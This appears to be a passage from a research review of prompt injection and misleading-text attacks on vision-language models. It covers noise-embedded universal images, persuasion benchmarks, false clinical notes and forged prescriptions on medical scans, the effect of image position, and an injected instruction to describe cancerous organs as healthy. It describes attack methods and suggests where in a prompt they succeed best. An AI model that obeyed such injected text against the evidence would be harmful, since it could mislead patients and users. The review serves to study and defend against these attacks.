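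A synthetic image of this kind doesn't look like a photograph, so a second program turned it into faint noise that could be added to any picture without changing any colour value by more than 16 on a scale of 255. Liu and Lao made 21 universal images, one for each combination of seven messages and three groups of models to train on. They added the noise from each to seven photographs and screenshots, then asked up to four small open models 15 questions about each altered picture. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers, one about the clean picture and one about the altered picture.

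A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each pair on two separate scales. The influence scale measures how much the answer differed from the clean one: not at all, slightly, substantially or completely. The injection scale measures how much of the attacker's message appeared: none, a fragment of its theme, a related variant, or the message itself. A simple program also compared the texts and counted an answer as changed if the similarity was below 0.85.

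| What happened to the answer | Share of 6,615 pairs |
|---|---|
| Text changed, according to the program | 66.4% |
| Changed substantially or completely, according to the judge | 46.6% |
| Contained any trace of the message | 0.756% |
| Contained the message or a related variant | 0.287% |
| Contained the message itself | 0.030% |

The last three rows correspond to 50, 19 and 2 pairs. A paper could truthfully report that the attack changed two-thirds of the answers, even though an attacker who wanted users to see a particular web address would almost always have failed.

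Including BLIP-2 makes both disruption and targeted injection look rarer than they were in the other models, because it accounts for a third of the pairs and its answers never changed. Liu and Lao suggest that its narrow connection between image and language model may filter out the noise. But their appendix shows that BLIP-2 repeated the question for both clean and altered images, so its unchanged answers are not evidence of resistance. Without BLIP-2, about 70% of answers changed substantially or completely, and 1.1% contained a trace of the message. Excluding it doesn't change the ratio between the two effects, because BLIP-2 showed neither.

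The program that makes the noise probably causes part of the gap, since it tends to lose specific wording. One model described account numbers when the attack's message asked for a card number. Liu and Lao did not report how often the synthetic images delivered their messages before this conversion, so the tiny injection rate applies to the two-step attack, not to universal images in general.

Liu and Lao do not compare the disruption figure with the effect of random noise of the same strength. The share of changed answers was between 66.2% and 66.5% for all seven messages, so random noise might have changed nearly as many.

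They also argue that injection works best on pictures of documents and screens, where a web address or account number would fit naturally. Both verbatim cases involved a screenshot of computer code. However, traces of any kind appeared in 29 of 3,780 pairs for the four pictures containing text and in 21 of 2,835 pairs for the three photographs, both just under 0.8%.

Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the main result. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled a sample and mostly agreed with the judge. The judge missed some weaker injections but produced no false positives. Correcting those misses would raise the injection rate, but it would still be far below the disruption rate.

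### Whether GhostPrompt's successes are targeted

*Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a follow-up to Luo et al., defines the attacker's goal as making several models output a specific text. But its test across models counts any incorrect output as a success, so it measures disruption.

GhostPrompt's measure is stricter, because the reply has to match the attacker's target. A match counts as injection on Liu and Lao's scales, so separating the two would not by itself reduce GhostPrompt's success rate to a fraction of a percent. The best evidence is the target "too late", which MiniGPT-4 gave as its reply 58% of the time on MS-COCO. A model would hardly ever give that reply to an ordinary question about a photograph, so confusion alone can't plausibly explain the result.

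Success rates for other targets are harder to interpret. "Yes" is often the correct answer to a question about a picture, and a model might say "I'm sorry" because the added words make no sense. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often models give these answers without an attack, so readers can't subtract that baseline from the success rates.

The matching rule also matters. In their published examples for "Yes", the reply opens with that word and then describes a bicycle, so the rule can't have required an exact match of the whole reply. The injected phrase also contains "yes", so if a match anywhere in the reply was enough, a model that only repeated its prompt would count as a success. BLIP-2 did repeat its prompts in Liu and Lao's experiment. Even the weakest baseline reached 30% for "too late" on MiniGPT-4, which is surprisingly high for such an odd reply. Publishing the matching rule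 and the results without an attack would help settle this.

A targeted injection does not necessarily override what the image shows, even if its success is measured perfectly. "Too late", for example, neither confirms nor denies anything in a picture. Claiming that the image is black would usually contradict the picture, as would "Yes" when the right answer is no, but Zeng and colleagues don't report how often the models answered correctly without the phrase.

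They did find that MiniGPT-4's strongest activations at the first word of the answer varied widely between images without the phrase but clustered tightly with it. They interpret this as the model prioritising the text over any visual input. But answers that begin with the same word would probably cluster anyway. In the two published examples, the model went on to describe a different bicycle for each image, so the picture apparently still influenced the rest of the reply. A direct test would count how often the phrase overrides the image on questions whose correct answer is no.

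## Experiments that set a false statement against a clear picture

To count overrides, researchers need questions that a model answers correctly from the picture, plus text that asserts a different answer. Several teams have run such experiments, but most wrote new text for each question. If a photograph shows a bird in flight, for example, the text might say that the bird is sitting. Whoever writes a universal phrase hasn't seen the picture, so the phrase can only give a general order, make a general claim or name one fixed answer, such as "no". Text fitted to the question should usually override the picture at least as often as a universal phrase, so these experiments give a rough upper limit on how often universal phrases work, not an estimate.

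### Persuasion after a correct answer

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, built a test called ConText-VQA. They gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs to 11 VLMs and kept the 920 that every model answered correctly, so accuracy is 100% before any false text is added, and nearly every error afterwards is an override. For each question they picked a plausible wrong option, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four texts in favour of it. The repetition text repeatedly asserts the wrong answer, the logical text cites invented visual evidence, the credibility text appeals to claimed expertise, and the emotional text uses evocative language.

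Each text arrived in a new turn, after the model had already answered. Mean accuracy after one round was 51.7%, but it varied widely between models and kinds of persuasion:

| Model | Repetition | Logical | Credibility | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
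| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 31.6% | 49.6% | 52.5% | 64.6% |
| Mean of all 11 models | 50.9% | 43.5% | 51.3% | 61.5% |

Extra length and a repeated question don't explain the drop. When neutral text of the same length replaced the persuasion, GPT-4o stayed at 99.2% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 97.8%.

Repetition is the closest of the four to a fixed phrase. Its template states that the wrong option is the answer and the right one is not, then adds a line insisting on this. GPT-4o followed the repetition text on almost three-quarters of the questions but resisted the more elaborate texts on about 80% or more. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the elaborate texts more often than repetition.

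All four texts contain the same statement of the wrong answer, so for GPT-4o, adding an argument made the attack much weaker. Perhaps an invented detail gives the model something to check against the picture that a bare contradiction doesn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that insistent text works on commercial models because they are trained to follow instructions closely. The experiment can't settle this, partly because the statement also changes position, coming first in the repetition text and last in the others.

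The results only partly fit Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that repetition mainly sways commercial models and logical appeals mainly sway open ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, resisted repetition far better than it resisted the other three texts, GPT-4o mini gave way to all four, and the smallest open model was most vulnerable to repetition. A phrase that works on one model may have little effect on another, even one from the same developer.

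The repetition template is still not universal, because it names both the wrong answer and the right one. An attacker would have to know the question and its answer in advance. The template also arrives after the model has answered, so it reads like a correction from the user, whereas most injections arrive before the model answers. The researchers turned off thinking mode and required bare answers, so the results are weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

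Mean accuracy fell to 40.5% after four rounds of persuasion, with most of the drop in the first round. When GPT-4o saw the false text only once, followed by three rounds of neutral text, its accuracy was 68.7% at the end, compared with 66.5% when the persuasion continued.

The false text worked more often on questions that need reasoning or outside knowledge (78%) than on questions about recognising objects (48%). These rates are more reliable as a ranking than as measurements, because their average, weighted by the number of questions of each type, is about 56%, while the overall error rate was only 48%.

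### False text in the same prompt

An earlier experiment found large effects when the false text came with the question. In March 2025, Deng and colleagues gave ten VLMs questions about pictures, along with a description that supported a wrong answer. They warned the models that the text might contain errors. On questions about everyday photographs, the false description lowered accuracy from 79% to 29% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 86% to 51% for Qwen2-VL-7B. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 78% to 71%, and Claude Sonnet's didn't fall. The researchers called this "blind faith in text", though the term describes the open models better than the strongest commercial ones.

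Unrelated Wikipedia passages hardly changed the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B or Qwen2-VL-7B. Text apparently has to be relevant to the question to do much harm, which is a problem for a universal phrase because it must seem relevant to every question.

Deng and colleagues also tested a task that resembles indirect injection. The models had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code, which the owner of a phishing site controls. When the code named a different brand, the accuracy of Molmo-7B, an open model, fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's stayed about the same.

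A false hint from the user can be much shorter. In *PENDULUM*, Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) asked 2,003 questions about 751 pictures, many chosen to be difficult, such as photographs of camouflaged objects. They asked each question with no hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong one, such as the wrong number of bananas.

| Model | No hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint | Correct answers lost to a wrong hint |
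|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 81% | 73% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 82% | 67% | 11% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 80% | 50% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52% | 61% | 46% | 25% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 48% | 69% | 28% | 48% |

The last column gives the override rate, which is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong divided by the model's accuracy without a hint. For GPT-5, this rate is a safer guide than the published accuracies, which are identical with a wrong hint and with no hint in all six categories of picture. That match could be a copying error.

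Results for one newer model, GPT-5.1, conflict. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models about pictures that defy common sense, with and without a false premise that matched ordinary expectations. On multiple-choice questions, the premise barely changed GPT-5.1's accuracy (77.5% to 77.2%). Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92% to 95%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66% to 55%.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) also used strange pictures, but GPT-5.1 did far worse. It answered 26.3% of the questions correctly from the image alone and only 7.9% when the prompt included one false sentence. On ordinary photographs, its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 39.1%.

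The wording of the false sentence probably explains part of the conflict. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the sentences in Lai and Huang's main test. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the strange pictures, GPT-5.1 answered 68% correctly. The other five models in the main test scored higher with Gemini's false sentences than with the image alone, although the two prompts also differed in other ways. A low score for one model with one set of sentences is therefore weak evidence about the effect of false text in general.

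Lai and Huang also tested weaker versions of the false text. On ordinary photographs, GPT-5.1 scored 64.1% with the weakest version and 62.5% with a stronger one, so only the original, more specific sentence lowered accuracy substantially. The versions differed in how confident they sounded as well as in how much detail they gave. If the detail made the difference, a universal phrase is at a disadvantage, because it has to work on any image and so can't describe a particular one.

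### Misleading notes beside chest X-rays

Medical images are a harder test, because doctors normally read them together with other information. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) builds a benchmark from 240 chest X-rays. For each one, a radiologist confirmed the main finding and chose a plausible but false alternative. The models received the X-ray with one of five kinds of context: the reason for the scan, an earlier report, a preliminary note, an earlier X-ray or an arrow drawn on the image. Each kind had a reliable and a misleading version. To make the misleading texts, the radiologist replaced the true finding with the false one and kept the other clinical details.

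The models chose from 12 possible findings. Lee and colleagues took the X-rays that each model classified correctly without context and counted how often the context made it switch to a wrong answer. They also counted how many of those switches went to the finding that the context suggested, which separates targeted injection from disruption. The averages for ten models were:

| Misleading context | Switched to a wrong answer | Share of switches that went to the suggested finding |
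|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the scan | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Misplaced arrow | 61.7% | 16.5% |
| Another patient's X-ray | 35.7% | 18.0% |

Misleading text usually led the model to give the attacker's answer, while misleading images mostly led to a variety of wrong answers. The images may have been less explicit than the text. Nobody checked how clearly they conveyed the false finding on their own.

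The newest models did not resist the notes better than average. GPT-5.5 switched its answer on 56 of the 73 X-rays it had classified correctly, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 52 of 68 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 38 of 51, or about 75% each (counts reconstructed from the published percentages). NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a small model built for chest X-rays, had the lowest rate, 49%. Medical training doesn't guarantee resistance, though, since MedGemma 1.5 switched 74% of the time.

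Some of this switching would happen with any note, since even accurate notes made the models abandon a correct answer 13.3% of the time. The gap between 13% and 78% is too large for general instability to explain, but some of the models' correct answers were probably guesses, which a note can easily change. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 classified only 30% of the X-rays correctly from the image alone and Claude Opus 4.7 only 21%, while random guessing would give about 8%. The models also had to reply with a single letter, and a different system prompt lowered GPT-5.5's switch rates.

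### One script for many questions

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to testing a universal phrase. It reports 19,200 conversations about medical scans, using 400 yes-or-no questions and four open models (three general-purpose Qwen models and MedGemma-4B). Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user argued for the opposite answer for up to ten turns.

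Of the three scripts, one relied on insistence alone, another cited a neighbour, then a nurse, then a doctor, and the last cited radiologists and hospital boards. Within each script, only the asserted answer changed from one question to the next, so the wording for "no" was the same for every scan where the correct answer was "yes" and can be reused across questions and images.

The models abandoned 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers, ranging from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma. These figures exclude conversations in which the system prompt said that all documents were synthetic. When those conversations are included, about two-thirds of the changed answers came right after the first message and almost all the rest came within the next two, so the long scripts were mostly unnecessary.

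In half of the conversations, the user also attached a picture of a fabricated prescription that gave the wrong answer as the diagnosis. The prescription was crude, with placeholder names for the doctor and patient. In the script where the user only insisted, adding the prescription raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 45.9% to 89.6%. In the script where the user cited radiologists, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's share from 77.7% to 50.9%. The messages in these conversations also mentioned the prescription, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the picture from that of the words.

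Telling the models that the documents were synthetic had mixed effects too. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 77.8% to 47.3% when the user cited radiologists but supplied no prescription. But it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 89.4% to 99.6% when an insistent user supplied a prescription.

Yes-or-no questions cannot distinguish disruption from targeted injection, because any change from the correct answer produces the answer the script was meant to elicit. A control in which the user argued for a model's own wrong first answer suggests that this matters. Qwen3-VL-8B still changed to the correct answer 47% of the time when the user only argued and 70% of the time when the user also attached the prescription. Ahmed and colleagues think the prescription may have sent the model back to the scan. The messages may also have implied that the first answer was wrong, and the model may have responded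 to that challenge more than to the answer they proposed. Questions with several options would help to separate these effects.

The scripts also came as user replies, after the model had answered. It remains unknown whether the first message would work as well inside the original prompt or in a third-party document.

### When deferring to the text is reasonable

A model is sometimes right to follow the text over the image. A patient's history helps radiologists read a scan, and a user may know things about a photograph that aren't visible in it. How much a model should defer to the text depends on how clear the image is and how reliable the text's source is.

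Suppose there are only two possible answers and the image and text disagree. The image-based answer is right with probability p, the text is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. Then

odds that the text is right = (1 − p)/p × r/(1 − r)

If the model is 90% sure from the image and the source is right 95% of the time, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the text, and the model should follow the text. If the model is 99% sure, the odds are about 5 to 1 against the text.

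By this standard, many of the switches in MC-CXR are defensible. The models were poor at reading the X-rays and had no indication that the notes might be false. Accurate notes raised GPT-5.5's overall accuracy from 30% to 71%, so relying on them is sensible unless many are false. The benchmark shows that a false note is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the models used the evidence badly.

PENDULUM tests correct hints as well as wrong ones. On average, correct hints raised Qwen-VL-Max's accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 15, so following hints would help the model whenever more than half of them were correct. But for some kinds of picture, the model depended almost entirely on the hint. On visual puzzles, it was right 43% of the time without a hint, 100% with a correct hint and 3% with a wrong one.

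The objection has less force against ConText-VQA. All 11 models, including one with only half a billion parameters, could answer its questions, and the repetition text contained no evidence. Accepting the false statement would be justified only if a model gave great weight to the user's word alone.

Deng and colleagues provide another check, because they also gave their models accurate descriptions. They looked at questions where a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone. Of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's answers that matched one or the other, 86.3% matched the text when it was true and 85.5% when it was false. The gap should be larger if a model compares the text with the picture, and it was 12 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter version.

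If models follow text because its source seems credible, the source's expertise should matter. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail in a model's reasoning about a scan, then showed the model the altered text under different labels. LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, was about equally likely to change its answer whether the label named a senior radiologist or a medical student. When the text was labelled as the model's own earlier finding, LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer 16% of the time, compared with 34% under the neutral label. MedGemma favoured the senior radiologist, but its rates across all four labels differed by at most 4.4 percentage points.

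The position of the altered text affected LLaVA-Med more than any label did. The model adopted the implied answer 33% of the time when the text appeared as evidence and 74% of the time when Bhowal and colleagues inserted it as the model's own earlier reasoning. MedGemma's rate rose only from 56% to 62%. However, most attackers can't insert text into the model's own turn.

The fabricated prescriptions produced behaviour that is harder to justify. In 385 conversations without a notice that the documents were synthetic, Qwen2.5-VL-7B explicitly rejected the prescription and kept the correct answer, but it later switched to the prescription's answer in 77% of them. Qwen3-VL-8B did so in only 11% of 513 such conversations. Sometimes a model rejected the prescription in the same reply that adopted its answer. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because the required format put the answer before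 the reason, so the model had already answered when it discussed the prescription.

The clearest way to answer the objection is to tell the model which source takes priority. Lai and Huang's prompt gave priority to the image, so following the false sentence went against both the instructions and the picture. GPT-5.1's accuracy on ordinary photographs still fell by 25 points.

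## Experiments that move the image instead of the phrase

Whether a phrase overrides an image depends on both the phrase and how strongly the image influences the answer. Several teams have tested how much that influence depends on the image's position by moving the image while keeping the words of the prompt the same. If an image has less influence in some positions, the same phrase should override it more often there. Most of these experiments use only an image and a question, with no false text, so they measure accuracy rather than overrides.

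### Accuracy at each image position

In *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Gan, Song and colleagues (2026) moved the image from before the text to after it in steps of 10% of the text tokens. Accuracy on four open models followed a U-shaped curve, highest with the image first, lower with the image last and lowest with the image in between. The researchers compare the dip to "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to make less use of material in the middle of a long prompt.

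Moving the image from first to last lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy across eight benchmarks from 62.2% to 53.4%. Idefics2, another open model, fell from 75.1% to 29.5% on one benchmark. The size of the dip when the image is in the middle is less certain, because the paper's table for that position repeats the image-last accuracies exactly on all seven benchmarks it covers. This is probably a copying error, so only the plotted curves show how large the dip is.

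Zhang found a different pattern in *Where the Image Sits* (November 2026), which tested seven open models on six datasets of multiple-choice questions, with the image placed at one of four boundaries in the text. Zhang ran each prompt through the model once and took the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the answer, without having the model write one.

| Place of the image | Mean accuracy | Answers that differ from image first |
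|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction (image first) | 70.8% | – |
| Between the instruction and the question | 70.9% | 4.2% |
| Between the question and the options | 67.4% | 18.5% |
| After all the text (image last) | 52.2% | 41.0% |

This method involves no random sampling, so the flips are not noise from repeated runs. The effect varied widely between models, though. Moving the image from first to last lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 37.6 for Idefics3-8B. When Idefics3 had to choose a pet's breed from 26 options, its accuracy fell from 59% to 2%, below the 4% expected from random guessing. Unfamiliarity with that order probably explains part of the loss in some models. The chat templates of the two LLaVA models, for example, always put the image first, so Zhang had to rearrange their tokens by hand.

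### Why one curve is U-shaped and the other falls

Zhang points out that the earlier models generated text, while these models only ranked the options. That difference probably explains little on multiple-choice questions, because a model that writes "B" has usually picked the most probable letter.

The insertion points explain the dip better. Gan and colleagues placed the image a given fraction of the way through the text, which will often have split a question or an answer option in two. Zhang's four positions never do this. Zhang also ran a version with fractions. Placing the image three-quarters of the way through the text gave lower accuracy than placing it last in 13 of the 24 combinations of Qwen model and dataset, compared with 5 of 18 for the other models. So at least some of the dip seems to come from interrupting the text, and the size of the dip depends on the model.

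Experiments that move a phrase could have the same problem. A phrase inserted at the exact midpoint of the text might cut the question in half, and any errors could then come from the broken question instead of the phrase.

### The grey-image control

Moving an image can flip an answer because the model gets less information from the picture in its new position, or because the block of visual tokens changes how the model processes the surrounding text. To separate these effects, Zhang replaced each image with a plain grey one of the same size. If the flips came only from lost visual information, moving the grey image should not change any answers.

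On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, moving the grey image from first to last flipped 19% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers, compared with 13% for the real photographs. The figures were 47% and 41% for LLaVA-OneVision, 62% and 66% for LLaVA-NeXT, and 39% and 72% for Idefics3. The position of the image block therefore affects answers even when the block shows nothing. But the grey figure should not be subtracted from the real one, because without a picture the models are mostly guessing, and a guess flips more easily than an answer based on clear evidence.

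In EuroSAT, the control's other dataset, models identify the type of land in a satellite image. The grey image flipped either all of a model's answers or none of them. EuroSAT uses the same ten options for every image, so once all the images are grey, the 300 prompts are apparently identical. A model without random sampling must then give the same answer 300 times, so its flip rate can only be 0% or 100%, and each rate amounts to a single observation. This is a simpler explanation than Zhang's interpretation that the effect depends on the model and the dataset.

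In a control more relevant to injection, Zhang kept the options in order but reassigned their letters, so that option A might become option C. This changed 15.5% of answers with the image first and 39.3% with the image last. When the image came last, answers depended more on the letter, which should have been irrelevant. An injected phrase that names a letter might therefore work better in that order, although nobody has tested this.

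### Combining two placements

Both teams propose to reduce the effect of position by running the same question with the image in two places. Zhang's version averages the probabilities from the first two places in the table:

p(option) = ½ × [p(option | image first) + p(option | image before the question)]

If the model gives option A 50% and option B 40% with the image first, but A 30% and B 60% with the image just before the question, the averages are 40% for A and 50% for B, so the answer is B. Across all models and datasets, averaging raised accuracy from 70.8% to 71.1%, and only 2.3% of the answers differed from those with the image first. That rate is low partly because the image-first probabilities make up half of the average, and the other placement already gave the same answer 96% of the time.

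Gan and colleagues designed their method, dual-order contrastive decoding, for models that write their answers token by token. The model processes an image-first copy and an image-last copy of the prompt in parallel. At each step, the method takes the 16 most probable next tokens from the image-last copy and scores each one:

score(token) = (1 − β) × log p(token | image last) + β × log p(token | image first)

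The token with the highest score goes into both copies, and the process repeats. With β at 0.5, a token needs reasonable support from both copies to be chosen. This method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 53.4% to 62.9%, slightly above the 62.2% it reached with the image first. Fine-tuning the model on more examples that mix images and text was much less effective.

The repair is of limited use because it doubles the number of sequences the model has to process and requires an image-first copy. A developer who can make that copy could use it alone and lose less than one point. In the test with the image in the middle, the paper's example settings set β to 1, which removes the other copy's probabilities from the score and would explain why the result is so close to image-first accuracy.

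Neither team tested its method against false text. An injected phrase would appear in both copies, so combining them would help only if the phrase worked in one copy and failed in the other.

### How an image can cut the answer off from the question

Gupta and Gandelsman (2026) confirmed in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* that image-last prompts do worse, with gaps of 6 to 26 percentage points on three models and three benchmarks. To find where in the network the problem arises, they copied internal vectors from an image-first run into an image-last run of the same question. This sharply improved accuracy when done in a narrow band of middle layers but had almost no effect in the early layers.

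They also repaired the problem by adjusting the model's weights slightly for each question, so that its image-last probabilities moved towards its image-first ones. InternVL2-8B rose from 35.5% to 61.5% on one benchmark, almost matching its image-first score of 61.6%. The repair does little to confirm the problem's location, because it recovered at least 25 points in all six bands of layers they tried.

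Abhinandan and colleagues found that a model with the image last fails to use the question, even though it attends more to the image. They compared the two orders on 150 items that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly with the image first and incorrectly with it last. With the image last, the position that produces the answer directed as much as 24% of its attention to the image, compared with 9% with the image first. Its attention to the question peaked at 7%, compared with 15%. Hundreds of visual tokens separated the question from the answer, and the model often committed early to a wrong answer suggested by the picture.

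Attention weights alone don't show what causes an answer, so they also blocked the answer position from attending to the question or to the image. For this test they used 250 yes-or-no items chosen without regard to the model's answers. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Blocked connection | Image first | Image last |
|---|---|---|
| From the answer to the question | −5.6 points | +0.4 points |
| From the answer to the image | 0.0 points | −9.6 points |

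The model relied on its direct connection to the question when the image came first and to the picture when the image came last. The other source could still have mattered despite the zeros, because information can also reach the answer through tokens in between. This is presumably how the picture influences the answer when the image comes first.

This explanation suggests that repeating the question after the image should help. Abhinandan and colleagues call this echoing and tested it on NaturalBench, which pairs two images with two questions and gives credit only if the model gets all four combinations right. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with the image last, 35.1% with the image first and 35.0% with the question on both sides. The repetition added about 27 tokens. Blank padding had no effect, and a short cue in place of the full question raised the score only to 29.2%, so the model needs the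 content of the question near the answer. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match similar captions to the right pictures, echoing scored 37.5%, compared with 31.8% for the image-first order.

Echoing recovered only about half of the loss in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gemma 3 27B had almost no loss to recover, since it scored 23.2% with the image last and 22.6% with it first. It is the largest of the five models and the only one whose image patches attend to each other in both directions, so either feature could explain the small difference.

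The same explanation fits most of Zhang's results. Moving the image from before the instruction to just after it does not lower accuracy, because the question and the options still follow the image. Accuracy starts to fall when the image separates the question from the answer, and it falls much further when the image separates the options from the answer too. Image-last prompts do badly largely because the image comes between the text and the answer.

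### Swapping the image with a false description

In a test of one small open model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5, Deng and colleagues found that text had more influence when it came before the image than after it. This held whether the text was true, false or irrelevant. They suggest that whichever comes first, text or image, has the stronger influence.

In a later paper, *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in that test. The text that swapped places with the image included the task instructions and a warning that the description might be wrong, as well as the description itself, so all three moved together. In their own test, they always put the instruction to answer from the image first and the question last, and swapped only the image and the false description.

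| Model and dataset | Image alone | Image, then false text | False text, then image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VQAv2 | 99.2% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Idefics3-8B, VQAv2 | 97.5% | 66.9% | 95.0% |
| Pixtral-12B, VQAv2 | 97.1% | 61.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GQA | 91.5% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| Idefics3-8B, GQA | 89.6% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| Pixtral-12B, GQA | 91.5% | 23.5% | 35.6% |

The figures are the share of answers that matched the image. In every row, false text lowered that share by 12 to 28 percentage points more when it came after the image than when it came before. Three speech models gave the same result with recordings in place of images. When the text was unrelated to the question, the order changed the vision models' share by less than 3 points, so the effect depends on the text conflicting with the image. Adding an instruction to trust the image over the description didn't remove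 the effect.

Li and colleagues also reproduced the earlier result. With the original prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the image's answer 42.6% of the time when the image came before the text and 28.9% when it came after. With their own prompt, the effect reversed, and the figures were 14.9% and 32.6%. They then kept the original instructions and warning but put them before both the image and the text, and the model again gave the image's answer more often when the image came second. This comparison may rest on only about 20 examples, but it suggests that the warning's position produced the earlier result. Perhaps an image placed after the warning weakens its effect by separating it from the answer, as can also happen with the question.

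The new result and the finding that image-last prompts do badly seem to conflict because the two experiments use "last" differently. Li and colleagues always put the question after both sources, so the image never came between the question and the answer. Zhang also found no loss of accuracy in that arrangement.

### What this predicts for an injection phrase

When the image comes first, these results mostly suggest that a phrase is more powerful at the end. Nearby text influences the answer position more easily than distant text, and Li and colleagues found that the later of two conflicting sources gains influence. The predicted advantage over the beginning may be small in a short prompt, since the block that weakened the question in the image-last prompts was hundreds of visual tokens long.

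Placing the image between the phrase and the question should weaken the phrase somewhat. With this order, shown in the last column of the table above, the false text still succeeded often, most of all on GQA, where two of the three models followed the picture less than half the time.

The prediction is less clear when the image comes after all the text. The image then separates both the phrase and the question from the answer, so both should have less direct influence on it. Moving the phrase from the beginning of the text to the end would hardly change its relative distance from the answer. But text before an image can change how a causal model encodes the image, and Zhang's test with reassigned letters suggests that irrelevant text can matter more in this order.

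Two experiments that moved text within a multimodal prompt show that the end isn't always the strongest place. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested retrieval, where a system looks up text passages and adds them to a question about an image. It reports that accuracy was higher with the passage first than with it last, whether the image was at the start or the end of the prompt. Whether the middle or the end was better depended on where the image was. With the image at the start, accuracy was 32.3% for a passage in the middle and 28.6% for one at the end. With the image at the end, accuracy was 21.8% for a passage in the middle and 25.4% for one at the end.

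The other experiment moved learned prompts. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes how its researchers trained one to three artificial tokens, which correspond to no words, to help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in pictures. They tried every order of image, learned tokens and text. Four of the six orders match the beginning and end of the text, and the average detection scores, out of 100, were:

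| | Learned tokens before the text | Learned tokens after the text |
|---|---|---|
| Image first | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| Image last | 6.9 | 8.7 |

Without learned tokens, the model scored 8.9. The tokens worked best at the beginning of the text with the image first, the opposite of what one would expect from their distance to the answer. However, the researchers trained new tokens for each order, so the content changed along with the position. Each score comes from a single run per dataset, and repeated runs varied by 20–28%, enough to account for the difference in the bottom row.

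These experiments can't show where an injection phrase works best, because none of them inserts an attack. The texts they moved were questions, descriptions, retrieved passages and helpful learned tokens. Even the false descriptions, which come closest to an attack, were each written for a single picture and contained no instructions. A model may respond quite differently to an instruction to ignore the picture than to a wrong description of it. The models were also all open and mostly small, and none had more than 27 billion parameters.

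An experiment that inserts an attack needs a separate baseline for each image position. In Zhang's data, moving the image from first to last raises the error rate by 18.6 percentage points even with no injection phrase in the prompt. A researcher who measured the baseline only with the image first would count those extra errors as successes for the attack.

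## Medical experiments that deliver a false instruction by different routes

Some medical researchers have added real attacks to prompts with images and varied how the attack reached the model. Clusmann and colleagues used one instruction, which told the model to name the organ in the picture and say it looked healthy. They tested it on pictures from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic views of gut tumours, and stained tissue slides. They could reuse the instruction on all 18 because it didn't depend on the picture, so this experiment comes closer than most to testing a universal phrase.

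### One instruction, three routes

The instruction arrived as typed text, as writing in the target picture, or as writing in another picture shown just before the target in the same conversation. A physician then checked whether each reply reported the lesion. Replies that refused, or that admitted to leaving out the pathology as instructed, did not count as misses. The team ran every version three times on each model between June and September 2024. Across all three routes, the models missed lesions at these rates:

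| Model and version date | Missed without injection | Missed with injection | Published attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core, May 2024 | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate should equal the difference between the two miss rates, but for Claude 3 Opus it is two points lower. The other columns imply a miss rate of about 68% rather than the reported 70%. The 70% is probably left over from the preprint, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2024), which covered only nine liver scans and gives the same miss rate from the same number of replies.

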